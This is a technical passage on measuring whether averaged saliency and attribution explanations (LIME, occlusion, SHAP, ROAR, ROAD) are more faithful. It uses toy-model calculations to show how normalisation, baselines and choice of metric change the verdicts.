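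Both tests need a way to break ties between pixels with equal scores. One of the methods in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) gives many pixels a score of zero, and the test then adds or removes those pixels in random order. Averaging such a sparse map with a denser one breaks the ties. An ensemble can therefore score better than a sparse member just by ordering that member's zero-score pixels sensibly.

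IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole image segments instead of single pixels. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, designed it because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the loss of one hardly matters. The test divides the image into L segments, ranks them by the mean absolute score of their pixels, and replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour. It then divides the output by its original value and measures the area above the curve:

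IROF(φ) = mean over images of the area above f(x∖S_k) / f(x), for k = 0 to L

A higher IROF score is better. Rieger and Hansen compared saliency maps with random removal on forty images to see whether the test distinguished an explanation from a random one. With the mean colour as the fill, the p-value was 0.0000036 for IROF and 0.043 for removing single pixels. With a black fill, IROF's p-value was 0.12, so its advantage depends on the fill as well as the segments.

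A method can get a fairly high IROF score without any knowledge of the network. On a network that diagnoses skin diseases, an edge detector scored 30.3, while LIME scored 23.2, Integrated Gradients 29.2 and random removal 19.2. Edges in the picture happened to indicate fairly well which segments mattered.

### Scale and order

The tests differ in how much of the attribution they use:

| Test | Multiply every score by 10 | Add 1 to every score | Keep the order but change the gaps |
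|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | can change | can change | can change |
| Faithfulness correlation, one subset size | same | same | can change |
| IROF | same | can change | can change |
| Deletion and insertion | same | same | same |

IROF ranks segments by the mean absolute score of their pixels, so the ranking depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one segment has two pixels with scores 0 and 10, and another has two pixels with scores 4 and 4. The means are 5 and 4, so the first segment ranks first. Taking the square root of every score keeps the pixels in the same order, but the means become 1.58 and 2, so the second segment ranks first. Adding a constant to every score affects the segment ranking only when some scores are negative, because IROF takes absolute values.

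Deletion and insertion tests suit a heat map that people use only to locate important regions. They don't measure whether a score of 4 corresponds to a change of 4 in the model's output. To check that, an ensemble needs scores in the same units as the output and a test such as infidelity.

### Turning an attribution into a surrogate

Any attribution in units of output can be turned into a surrogate after the fact. The surrogate starts from the prediction f(x) and subtracts the score of each absent feature:

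g(z) = f(x) − Σᵢ φᵢ·(1 − zᵢ)

This anchors g at the explained input, so g always equals f there. The average of LIME's (4, 1, 1) and occlusion's (4, 2, 2) is (4, 1.5, 1.5), and its anchored surrogate is −1 + 4·z1 + 1.5·z2 + 1.5·z3.

On each mask, the anchored surrogate's error is the difference between the predicted and the actual drop, so infidelity over a set of removals is the surrogate's mean squared error on the same masks. A user who sees only the scores and the prediction can reconstruct this surrogate but not the one LIME fitted, because that one has its own intercept.

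The anchored surrogate also matches f on the empty input if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list this property, completeness, among the axioms that distinguish attribution methods. LIME's scores for the small model are complete, but the averaged scores add up to 7 instead of 6, so their surrogate gives −1 on the empty input, where f gives 0. If every member is complete for the same baseline, the average is complete too.

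A Grad-CAM map has no usable units, so an evaluator would have to fit a multiplier as well as an intercept. With both fitted, R² is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. For the average of LIME and occlusion on all eight masks, this R² is 0.927.

### One average, three verdicts

The small model has eight possible removals, including the one that removes nothing. The predicted drops are:

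| Features removed | Actual drop | LIME | Occlusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, or 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| all | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The third and fourth rows each stand for two removals. The average is never the closest of the three unless they tie, but it also never misses by more than 1, and occlusion twice misses by 2. Scoring the same attributions in three ways gives three different verdicts on the average:

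| Attribution | Surrogate error, intercept refitted | R² | Infidelity, all eight removals | Outputs during deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (4, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.947 | 0.5 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |
| Occlusion (4, 2, 2) | 0.75 | 0.842 | 1.0 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |
| Average (4, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.375 | 0.921 | 0.375 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |

The average necessarily has a higher surrogate error than LIME, because LIME's fit minimises this error. Refitting occlusion's intercept reduces its error, which was 1.0 with an intercept of −2, but the error is still higher than LIME's.

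The average has lower infidelity than either member. The slopes and masks are the same as before, so only the intercept can account for the change. LIME fits best with an intercept of −0.5, and anchoring it at the prediction moves the intercept to 0 and doubles its error. The average's best intercept is −1, which is also its anchored intercept, so anchoring doesn't increase its error. The members' errors partly cancel in the average, but the best possible attribution for this test is still better than the average. It is (4.25, 1.25, 1.25), with an infidelity of 0.3125.

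Averaging does not change the deletion result. All three attributions rank feature 1 first and tie the other two, so deletion gives outputs of 6, 2, 0 and 0 for each, with an area under the curve of 1.67. Insertion gives 0, 4, 4 and 6 for all three.

The average's advantage on infidelity also depends on which features the test removes. If the test removes only one feature at a time, infidelity is 0 for occlusion, 0.17 for the average and 0.67 for LIME. If it removes only all three features at once, infidelity is 0 for LIME, 1 for the average and 4 for occlusion. In both cases, the average falls between LIME and occlusion. These eight masks can't show whether different tests favour the same explanation on real networks.

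### Putting the scores on a common scale

Unlike the average of LIME and occlusion, most ensembles mix scores in different units. Mahlau and Nolde combined seven methods, including RISE, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad, whose scores are usually small numbers around zero, and PolyCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose scores can be any positive number. Without normalisation, PolyCAM's large scores dominated the average. Three common remedies are:

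min-max: (φᵢ − min φ) / (max φ − min φ)

z-score: (φᵢ − mean of φ) / (standard deviation of φ)

L1: φᵢ / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

Min-max normalisation scales every map to run from 0 to 1, but it uses only the highest and lowest scores. Smooth maps with many high values, such as those of Grad-CAM and RISE, still contribute more to the average than sparse maps do. Z-score and L1 normalisation use all the scores. For a plain average of the seven methods on a ResNet18 network, Mahlau and Nolde found that min-max gave the best insertion score, while L1 and the similar L2 normalisation gave the best deletion score. They chose z-score, which came a close second on both, as the best compromise.

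Normalisation also sets the members' weights. On the small model, L1 normalisation divides LIME's scores by 6 and occlusion's by 8, so an equally weighted average of the normalised scores gives LIME 57% of the weight and occlusion 43% in the original units.

The effect on infidelity can be severe. For each row in the table below, LIME and occlusion were normalised and then averaged. The last column shows the infidelity after multiplying that average by the constant that gives the lowest infidelity. For comparison, an attribution of all zeros has an infidelity of 17.

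| Normalisation | Average | Infidelity | Infidelity after best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.375 | 0.37 |
| L1 | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) | 12.5 | 0.35 |
| Min-max | (1, 0, 0) | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Z-score | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | 15.6 | 15.5 |

L1 normalisation only shrinks the scores, so a single multiplier can restore them. Min-max subtracts the lowest score first, which leaves features 2 and 3 with scores of zero. Z-scores are worse, because subtracting the mean makes two positive contributions negative. The average then predicts that removing feature 2 raises the output, when removing it actually lowers the output by 2, and no positive multiplier can correct the sign. All four versions still have the same deletion and insertion scores.

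*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) gives the same warning about signs for z-scores and for a version that subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range. Its third option keeps the signs because it divides by a standard deviation without subtracting anything. The paper computes these statistics across all images rather than for each image, which preserves the difference between images with strong and weak attributions.

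Their experiment averaged twelve methods on a ResNet-18 network and scored the result by pixel flipping, a metric similar to deletion, where lower is better. The average scored 0.023 with either z-scores or the option that keeps the signs, but 0.061 with the median version. Individually, the twelve methods had a mean score of 0.051. Changing the normalisation therefore turned a clear improvement into a loss, even though pixel flipping tests only the order of the pixels. Normalisation that treats every pixel alike preserves the order within each map, but it can change the order in the average.

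Centring can also make IROF remove segments in the wrong order. Suppose three segments have scores of 5, 4 and 0. Their z-scores are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. IROF ranks by absolute value, so it would remove the least important segment first.

Researchers who report infidelity for an ensemble therefore have to say how they scaled it. Decker and colleagues start with ensemble members whose scores lie between 0 and 1, then apply the normalisation in Yeh and colleagues' code when they compute infidelity. Their figures can be compared with one another but not with values computed from the formula alone.

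### Better than which member?

Saying that an ensemble improves fidelity can mean that it beats its average member, its best member, or the member a user would have chosen in advance. These standards can lead to different conclusions. The average of LIME and occlusion has a surrogate error of 0.375, which is better than the members' mean of 0.5 but worse than the best member's 0.25. Its infidelity over all eight removals is also 0.375, which is better than both the members' mean of 0.75 and the best member's 0.5.

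Doing at least as well as the average member is the easiest standard, and for some measures it is guaranteed. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average attribution's distance from the ideal one is at most the mean of the members' distances. They conclude that "we do better than when using one explanation function alone", but the proof doesn't support that. Suppose the ideal attribution is occlusion's (4, 2, 2), as it is when features are removed one at a time. LIME's distance from it is then 1.41, occlusion's is 0 and the average's is 0.71. The average's distance equals the mean of its members' distances, and occlusion alone would have given a perfect explanation.

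Decker and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for infidelity, but an ensemble that meets it can still be worse than its best member. On a ResNet18 network, their seven methods had a mean infidelity of 3.19. The ensemble that simply averages their explanations scored 2.928, about 8% better than that mean but very slightly worse than the best method, SmoothGrad, at 2.916. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compare their ensembles with the mean of the component methods, so the drop from 0.051 to 0.023 doesn't show that an ensemble beat the best of the twelve.

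The right baseline for an ensemble depends on what the user would otherwise do. For someone who would pick a method at random, it is the average score of the members, since that is what a random choice gives on average. For someone who always uses LIME, it is LIME, even if LIME is the weakest member. Someone who would first test every method on other images should compare the ensemble with the method that scored best in that test. That method may do slightly worse on new images than in the test, since part of its lead may have been luck.

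Mahlau and Nolde recommend using all the available methods, arguing that measuring every member and searching for the best combination would be tedious in practice. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an ensemble has to run all its members on every input it explains, whereas a user who tests the members once can then run only the best one. The recommendation makes more sense when the best method varies between kinds of image or network, because an earlier test is then a poor guide.

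A stricter version of the best-member standard compares the ensemble with the best method for each image. Suppose method A has errors of 1 and 5 on two images, method B has errors of 4 and 2, and an ensemble has an error of 2.5 on both. The ensemble has a lower mean error than either method (2.5 against 3), but A is better on the first image and B is better on the second. Decker and colleagues found that the best weights for their methods varied between images over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the best method for one image may often be a poor choice for another.

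## Do the fidelity tests agree with one another?

Fidelity tests can disagree even on the small model. Occlusion scores better than LIME on infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time, but worse when it removes all three at once. Tests with different formulas have more ways to disagree, so an ensemble may do better on one test and worse on another. Removal tests also share the weakness of running the black box on inputs unlike any in its training data.

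### Criteria that reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues (2026) define such conflicts precisely. Two criteria are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. Ties don't count. On the small model, deletion scores LIME and occlusion equally, so it doesn't conflict with infidelity there. The two versions of infidelity, one that removes single features and one that removes all three, do conflict.

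The paper compares infidelity with two criteria that DeYoung and colleagues designed for text. Both score a rationale R, a set of features chosen as important but not scored individually. The k highest-scoring features of an attribution can serve as R.

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(only R present)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x∖R)

Sufficiency is the output lost when only R remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the output lost when R is removed, so higher is better. In the small model, features 1 and 2 have a sufficiency of 6 − 4 = 2 and a comprehensiveness of 6 − 0 = 6. Features 2 and 3 do worse on both, with a sufficiency of 4 and a comprehensiveness of 2.

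Shanklin and colleagues then build a model with four features on which all three criteria conflict. Its output is 20 with every feature present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses only those single removals.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
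|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other features are present, but very little when most of them are removed.

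The example proves that conflicts are possible, but not that they are common. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ranked eight attribution methods twice, using a real image network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures. One ranking came from removing the most important pixels first, which resembles comprehensiveness, and the other came from removing the least important pixels first, which resembles sufficiency. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero, so a method's rank on one test did not help predict its rank on the other.

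### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these conflicts aren't measurement errors. An attribution such as (12, 3, 2, 1) could be meant to predict changes, rank features or select them, and each use needs a different test. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, which response they score highly and how they combine the results. Settling such a conflict requires deciding what the explanation is for, and a more precise metric can't replace that decision.

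Their case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values, computed relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

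Features 2 and 3 of the small model interact in the same way, but here the interaction affects a borrower. Scoring each factor by removing it alone would fix this case, but it would fail when two factors are both bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one factor then leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero.

Shanklin and colleagues advise reporting a test's full specification and the reasons for choosing it. In the credit case, the law and the purpose of the notice support comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the notice explains why the applicant didn't qualify. Neither settles how to treat interactions, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open. Their advice makes a choice of test easier to criticise, but it doesn't always identify the right test.

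### The unfamiliar-input objection

The main objection to removal tests applies to nearly all of these criteria. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output drops, the network may have lost information it was using, or the drop may be due to the unusual image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged this way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network couldn't use it. The new networks may also have learned to use clues that the original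 ignored, so the gap doesn't only measure how strange the damaged pictures were to the original network.

This effect can make a bad explanation score well. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. As they removed the uninformative features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good.

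### Retraining after removal: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) as a remedy. It computes an attribution for every training and test picture, replaces the top-scoring share of pixels with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall in accuracy means a better score. On the 16-feature dataset, ROAR exposed the bad ranking because accuracy stayed level until the twelve useless features were gone.

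ROAR requires a lot of computation. The original study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limits its ROAR test to CIFAR-10 for this reason.

A deeper problem is that ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more an indicator of the dataset's key features. Suppose an input has two random bits, the label equals the first bit, and a faulty model relies on the second. A faithful attribution marks the second bit, but removing that bit doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy. An attribution that always marks the first bit, whatever the model does, gets a perfect score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses a similar two-bit example to prove that an attribution can lose all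 its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. Redundancy causes errors in the other direction, because if two features carry the same information, removing the one the model used may not lower the retrained accuracy.

Song and colleagues also found a bias towards smooth maps. They blurred attribution maps without using the network, the image or the label, so the blur couldn't add any information about the model. Yet it improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, though some of the differences were small. The likely cause is the shape of the removed regions. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

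Averaging several noisy maps usually gives a smoother one, so part of an ensemble's gain on ROAR could come from smoothness. But in Hooker and colleagues' tests, plain SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did no better than random removal. Squaring the maps before averaging, or taking their variance, did far better, and those two versions tended to remove whole objects. They may have scored well because they located the objects the network used or because they made large holes, and the ROAR score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, beside its score. An ensemble could also be compared again with its best member after blurring that member to the same smoothness.

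### Filling in the removed pixels: ROAD

Another fault in ROAR, which Rong and colleagues identified, is that the holes themselves can reveal the class. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution leads ROAR to remove the object, leaving a hole in its place. A retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the black-and-white masks, with no picture content, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

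Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the missing pixels hard to detect. It estimates each one as a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves their equations together. It adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact fit. ROAD then runs the original network on the repaired pictures without retraining it.

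With this fill, the correlation between the method rankings from the two removal orders rose from about zero to 0.58 without retraining and 0.61 with it. Retraining also changed the rankings less. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed colour. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

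A correlation of 0.58 still allows considerable disagreement between the tests. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding important ones. Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right, since they can share a bias. For example, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons in Song and colleagues' experiments. The fill also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar. It has no direct equivalent for words or table columns, and across a whole missing superpixel it produces a smooth patch that may itself be an unusual input for the network.

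### Training the model on masked inputs

Another reply to the objection is to train the model on masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of an alteration to within a stated tolerance, much as the infidelity measure does. Validity requires that the model's training covered the kind of altered input used in the test. A test that fills holes with an arbitrary colour therefore fails the validity condition, whatever its score, unless training included such holes.

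Their model, Steerling-8B, is an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to restore randomly masked words. It therefore learned that the mask symbol gives no information about the word in that position. Madsen and colleagues use the mask symbol as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

The method requires a specially trained model, so it can't be applied to an existing black box as it stands. Training Steerling-8B took 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Madsen and colleagues mention fine-tuning on masked inputs as a lighter option with weaker guarantees, but the fine-tuned model is not quite the one the user wanted to explain.

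The argument for validity also has a gap, because Integrated Gradients evaluates the model at points between the mask symbol and the real word, while training used only whole words and whole masks. The paper's interpretability metrics cover the model's internal concepts, so they don't show how well the word scores predict the effect of masking a word.

The criteria would still conflict even with perfect validity. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, the disagreement comes from how the features interact, and it would remain if the model had been trained on every possible mask.

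### An audit with flat scores

A test can also fail to separate two explanations at all. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on food-security data from Madagascar, with 253 records, 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. For 30 test records, they replaced the k highest-scoring features with their means and computed

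F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x∖S_k)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

Here S_k is the set of replaced features and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table gives the average scores for two of the models: XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network.

| Model and method | Top 3 replaced | Top 10 | Top 41 | Top 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
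| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

F_k is 1 if replacing the top features leaves the output unchanged, and 0.5 if the output halves. A high score therefore means that the supposedly important features hardly mattered. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it the other way round and conclude that LIME's top three features were "genuinely important" to the neural network. By their formula, replacing those three features changed the output by only about 1.6% on average, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. The test does separate the two methods on the neural network, but it favours SHAP.

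The mistake also affects the audit's overall result, a "Trust Score" that averages fidelity with a measure of stability. On the neural network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP scores 0.729. Reversing fidelity so that larger changes count as better changes the scores to about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which ranks SHAP above LIME.

For XGBoost, replacing three features changed the output by 38% on average, and replacing 79 more did not change that average. The curve may be flat because the model relies on very few features and both methods ranked them at the top, which would be a sign of success. It may also be flat because almost any three features would have given the same score. For some XGBoost predictions, SHAP assigned zero to every feature, which made the choice of a top three arbitrary. Replacing three random features would help distinguish these cases, but the audit compares SHAP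 and LIME only with each other.

The average also doesn't always show how individual records changed. A mean of 0.620 could come from every output falling by 38%, or from 62% of the outputs staying the same while the rest fell to zero. Ralinirina and colleagues blame overconfidence, meaning outputs that are always close to 0 or 1. But they also write that overconfidence pushes the score towards 1, which doesn't explain a value of 0.620.

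We can learn little about either method from the last column of the table, because with 82 of the 83 features replaced, any two rankings leave nearly the same input and their scores have to converge. Only the early columns can separate one ranking from another, and for XGBoost they don't. SHAP and LIME could still differ in how faithful they are to the model, but this test can't tell them apart. If an average of the two also scored 0.620, that would be no evidence for or against combining them.

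### What "more faithful" has to specify

Anyone who claims that an ensemble is more faithful needs to specify the test, including its formula, whether higher or lower scores are better, how many features it removes and whether it retrains the model. They also need to report the baseline value or method used to fill in the removed features, because changing it can change how the explanation methods rank. In Rong and colleagues' experiment, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and best when they were filled with ROAD's method, although both tests removed the most important pixels first.

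A claim that an ensemble improves fidelity should state which inputs the researchers used, how many there were and how many random removals they made for each. It should report the spread across inputs as well as the mean, since the XGBoost audit shows how much a mean can hide. It must also say whether the ensemble was compared with the average member, the best member, or a member chosen in advance on other data. A random ranking is a useful control for any test, and a blurred copy of the best member is useful for image maps.

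A complete claim about the small model would be that the average of LIME and occlusion has lower infidelity than either method alone over all eight possible removals, with absent features set to 0.

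## When does averaging explanations raise fidelity?

On the small model f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3, the average of LIME and occlusion had lower infidelity than either method alone. This is because, for any score that is a mean squared error, the error of an average exactly equals the mean error of its members minus their spread, which measures how far the members' predictions lie from the average prediction. The spread is never negative, so the error of an average is never higher than the mean error of its members, though it can easily be higher than the error of the best member.

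### The error and spread identity

The derivation starts with a single removal. Member k predicts a change pₖ, which is the sum of its scores for the removed features, and the output actually changes by Δ. The member's error is eₖ = pₖ − Δ. Averaging the attributions with weights wₖ that add up to 1 also averages the predictions and the errors, so the ensemble's error is ē = Σ wₖ·eₖ. The standard formula for a variance then gives

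ē² = Σ wₖ·eₖ² − Σ wₖ·(eₖ − ē)²

Δ cancels out of the last bracket, because eₖ − ē is the same as pₖ − p̄, where p̄ is the average prediction. Taking the mean over all the removals in the test gives

infidelity of the average = weighted mean infidelity of the members − spread

For example, removing feature 2 lowers the small model's output by 2. LIME predicts a drop of 1 and occlusion a drop of 2, so their squared errors are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The averaged explanation predicts a drop of 1.5, so its squared error is 0.25. This is 0.25 below the mean error, and the difference equals the spread of the two predictions around their average. On this removal, the averaged explanation has a smaller error than LIME but a larger one than occlusion.

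Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the identity for neural networks that predict a number. They called the spread "ambiguity" and noted that estimating it doesn't require the right answers. For attributions, the spread likewise depends only on the members' scores and on which features the test removes, so a user can compute exactly how much an average improves on its average member without running the black box again. Judging whether the average is good still requires the members' errors, and therefore runs of f.

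Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, applied this argument to explanations. They assumed that each image has a "true" explanation and showed that the average map's squared distance from it is smaller than the members' mean squared distance, unless all the members are identical. The proof holds for any target, including a wrong one, which limits what it can establish. For example, if (0, 3, 3) were declared the true explanation of the small model, LIME's squared distance from it would be 24, occlusion's would be 18, and their average's would be 20.5, which is again below the mean of 21.

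Decker and colleagues replaced the hypothetical target with quantities that a user can measure. Their version covers every score of the form

Q(φ) = E[ ‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖² ]

Here γ₁ is a linear map applied to the attribution, and γ₂ is the target for the result. For infidelity, γ₁ selects the removed features and γ₂ is the actual change in output, so the target comes from the black box. The same class also includes a score for how closely a map matches a region that an expert marked in advance. The same proof therefore shows that averaging improves plausibility over the average member, and whether the result is about fidelity depends only on the choice of γ₂.

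### When the average beats its best member

Over all eight removals, LIME's infidelity is 0.5 and occlusion's is 1.0, for a mean of 0.75. Subtracting their spread of 0.375 gives the averaged explanation an infidelity of 0.375. This is lower than LIME's because the two methods err on different removals. LIME is wrong only when exactly one of features 2 and 3 is missing, and occlusion only when both are.

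Weighting LIME twice as heavily as occlusion gives lower infidelity than equal weights. With a weight of w on occlusion and 1 − w on LIME, the infidelity is 0.5 − w + 1.5w², which reaches its minimum of 0.333 at w = 1/3. The attribution is then (4, 1.33, 1.33).

For any two methods, let A be the better one, B the worse one, and D the mean squared gap between their predictions. The identity then gives two conditions:

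- An equal average beats A only if D is more than twice the difference between the two infidelities.
- Some positive weight on B improves on A only if D is more than that difference.

LIME and occlusion meet both conditions, with D = 1.5 and a difference in infidelity of 0.5. Suppose instead that LIME is combined with a bad method that scores the three features (0, 3, 3), giving no credit to the most important one. The bad method's infidelity is 6.5. Its equal average with LIME is (2, 2, 2), which has an infidelity of 2.0. This is lower than the members' mean of 3.5 but four times LIME's 0.5. D and the difference in infidelity are both 6, so the best weight on the bad method is zero.

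| Members and weights | Average | Members' mean infidelity | Spread | Infidelity of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and occlusion, equal | (4, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| LIME 2/3, occlusion 1/3 | (4, 1.33, 1.33) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| LIME and the bad method, equal | (2, 2, 2) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| All three, equal | (2.67, 2, 2) | 2.67 | 1.44 | 1.22 |

The spread between LIME and the bad method is four times the spread between LIME and occlusion, yet only the second pair makes a useful ensemble. Advice to combine diverse methods is therefore incomplete, because diversity helps if the members are about equally accurate, and much of the spread in the first pair exists only because one member is very inaccurate. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise found that a network in an ensemble can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight is zero.

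The last row shows that comparing an ensemble with its average member can make a worse ensemble look better. Adding the bad method to LIME and occlusion raises the ensemble's infidelity from 0.375 to 1.22. But the ensemble's advantage over its average member grows from 50% to 54%, because the bad method raises the members' average infidelity by an even larger factor.

Rieger and Hansen justify equal weights by assuming that all the methods are equally good estimators. Under that assumption, the average member and the best member have the same error, and any spread among the members gives the ensemble a lower error than both. The justification depends entirely on this assumption, which a user can check only by scoring the members. The user can then set weights from those scores, as in Decker and colleagues' method, which fits weights separately for each input.

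### Scores that the identity doesn't cover

The identity holds only for a squared error and a plain weighted average. Deletion, insertion and correlation scores are not squared errors, and an average can be worse than every member on them. In a second model, f = 6·z1·z3, feature 2 does nothing. Two methods score the model's features (5, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 5). Each ranks a necessary feature first, so deletion takes the output from 6 to 0 in one step, and the area under the curve is 1. Their average, (2.5, 4, 2.5), ranks the useless feature first, so deletion gives outputs of 6, 6, 0 and 0, and the area rises to 3, which is a worse score. The infidelity over all eight removals still falls, from 9.5 for each method to 6.375 for the average, as the identity implies. Bhatt and colleagues measure faithfulness as a correlation and call it "even harder to aggregate" than to define.

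Rescaling can also break the guarantee. Some infidelity code multiplies each attribution by its own best constant before scoring it, so the rescaled average is no longer the average of the rescaled members. Suppose LIME's attributions for the original small model are a hundred times too small, and a user averages them with the bad method's. After rescaling, LIME's infidelity is 0.33 and the bad method's is 6.33, with a mean of 3.33. The average explanation's infidelity is 6.23, because the bad method's larger numbers dominate it. Putting the members on a common scale before averaging avoids this, but the guarantee then applies to the scaled members.

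Other ways of combining scores have no such guarantee either. The median of LIME, occlusion and the bad method is (4, 2, 2), with an infidelity of 1.0. This is better than the mean's 1.22, because a median ignores one outlier, but still twice LIME's. Rieger and Hansen also propose dividing each averaged score by the members' standard deviation plus a constant, which lowers the scores of features on which the methods' scores differ. With a constant of 1, this changes the average of LIME and occlusion from (4, 1.5, 1.5) back to (4, 1, 1) and raises the infidelity back to 0.5. The two methods scored features 2 and 3 differently because those features interact, and lowering their scores for that reason made the explanation less accurate.

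### Nothing beats LIME on LIME's own loss

Without a penalty, LIME fits the intercept and coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error L. Any ensemble that ends in one score per feature also defines a linear surrogate, whatever its intercept, so its L can't be lower than LIME's on the same features, weights and samples.

The size of the loss follows from a property of least squares: the errors of the fitted surrogate g are uncorrelated with every feature. If h is any other linear surrogate, the cross term in its squared error therefore vanishes, and

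error of h = error of g + weighted mean of (h − g)²

On the small model, with equal weights on all eight masks, LIME's error is 0.25. Giving occlusion a weight of w in an ensemble and refitting the intercept raises the error to 0.25 + 0.5w² for any positive w, or 0.375 for an equal average. The argument applies to votes, products and weights fitted to each image as well as averages, since it depends only on the form of the result. It also applies to R², which depends on the same error divided by a fixed quantity. If a combined method has a higher R² than unpenalised LIME on the samples LIME was fitted to, something other than the combination must have changed, such as the segmentation or the kernel.

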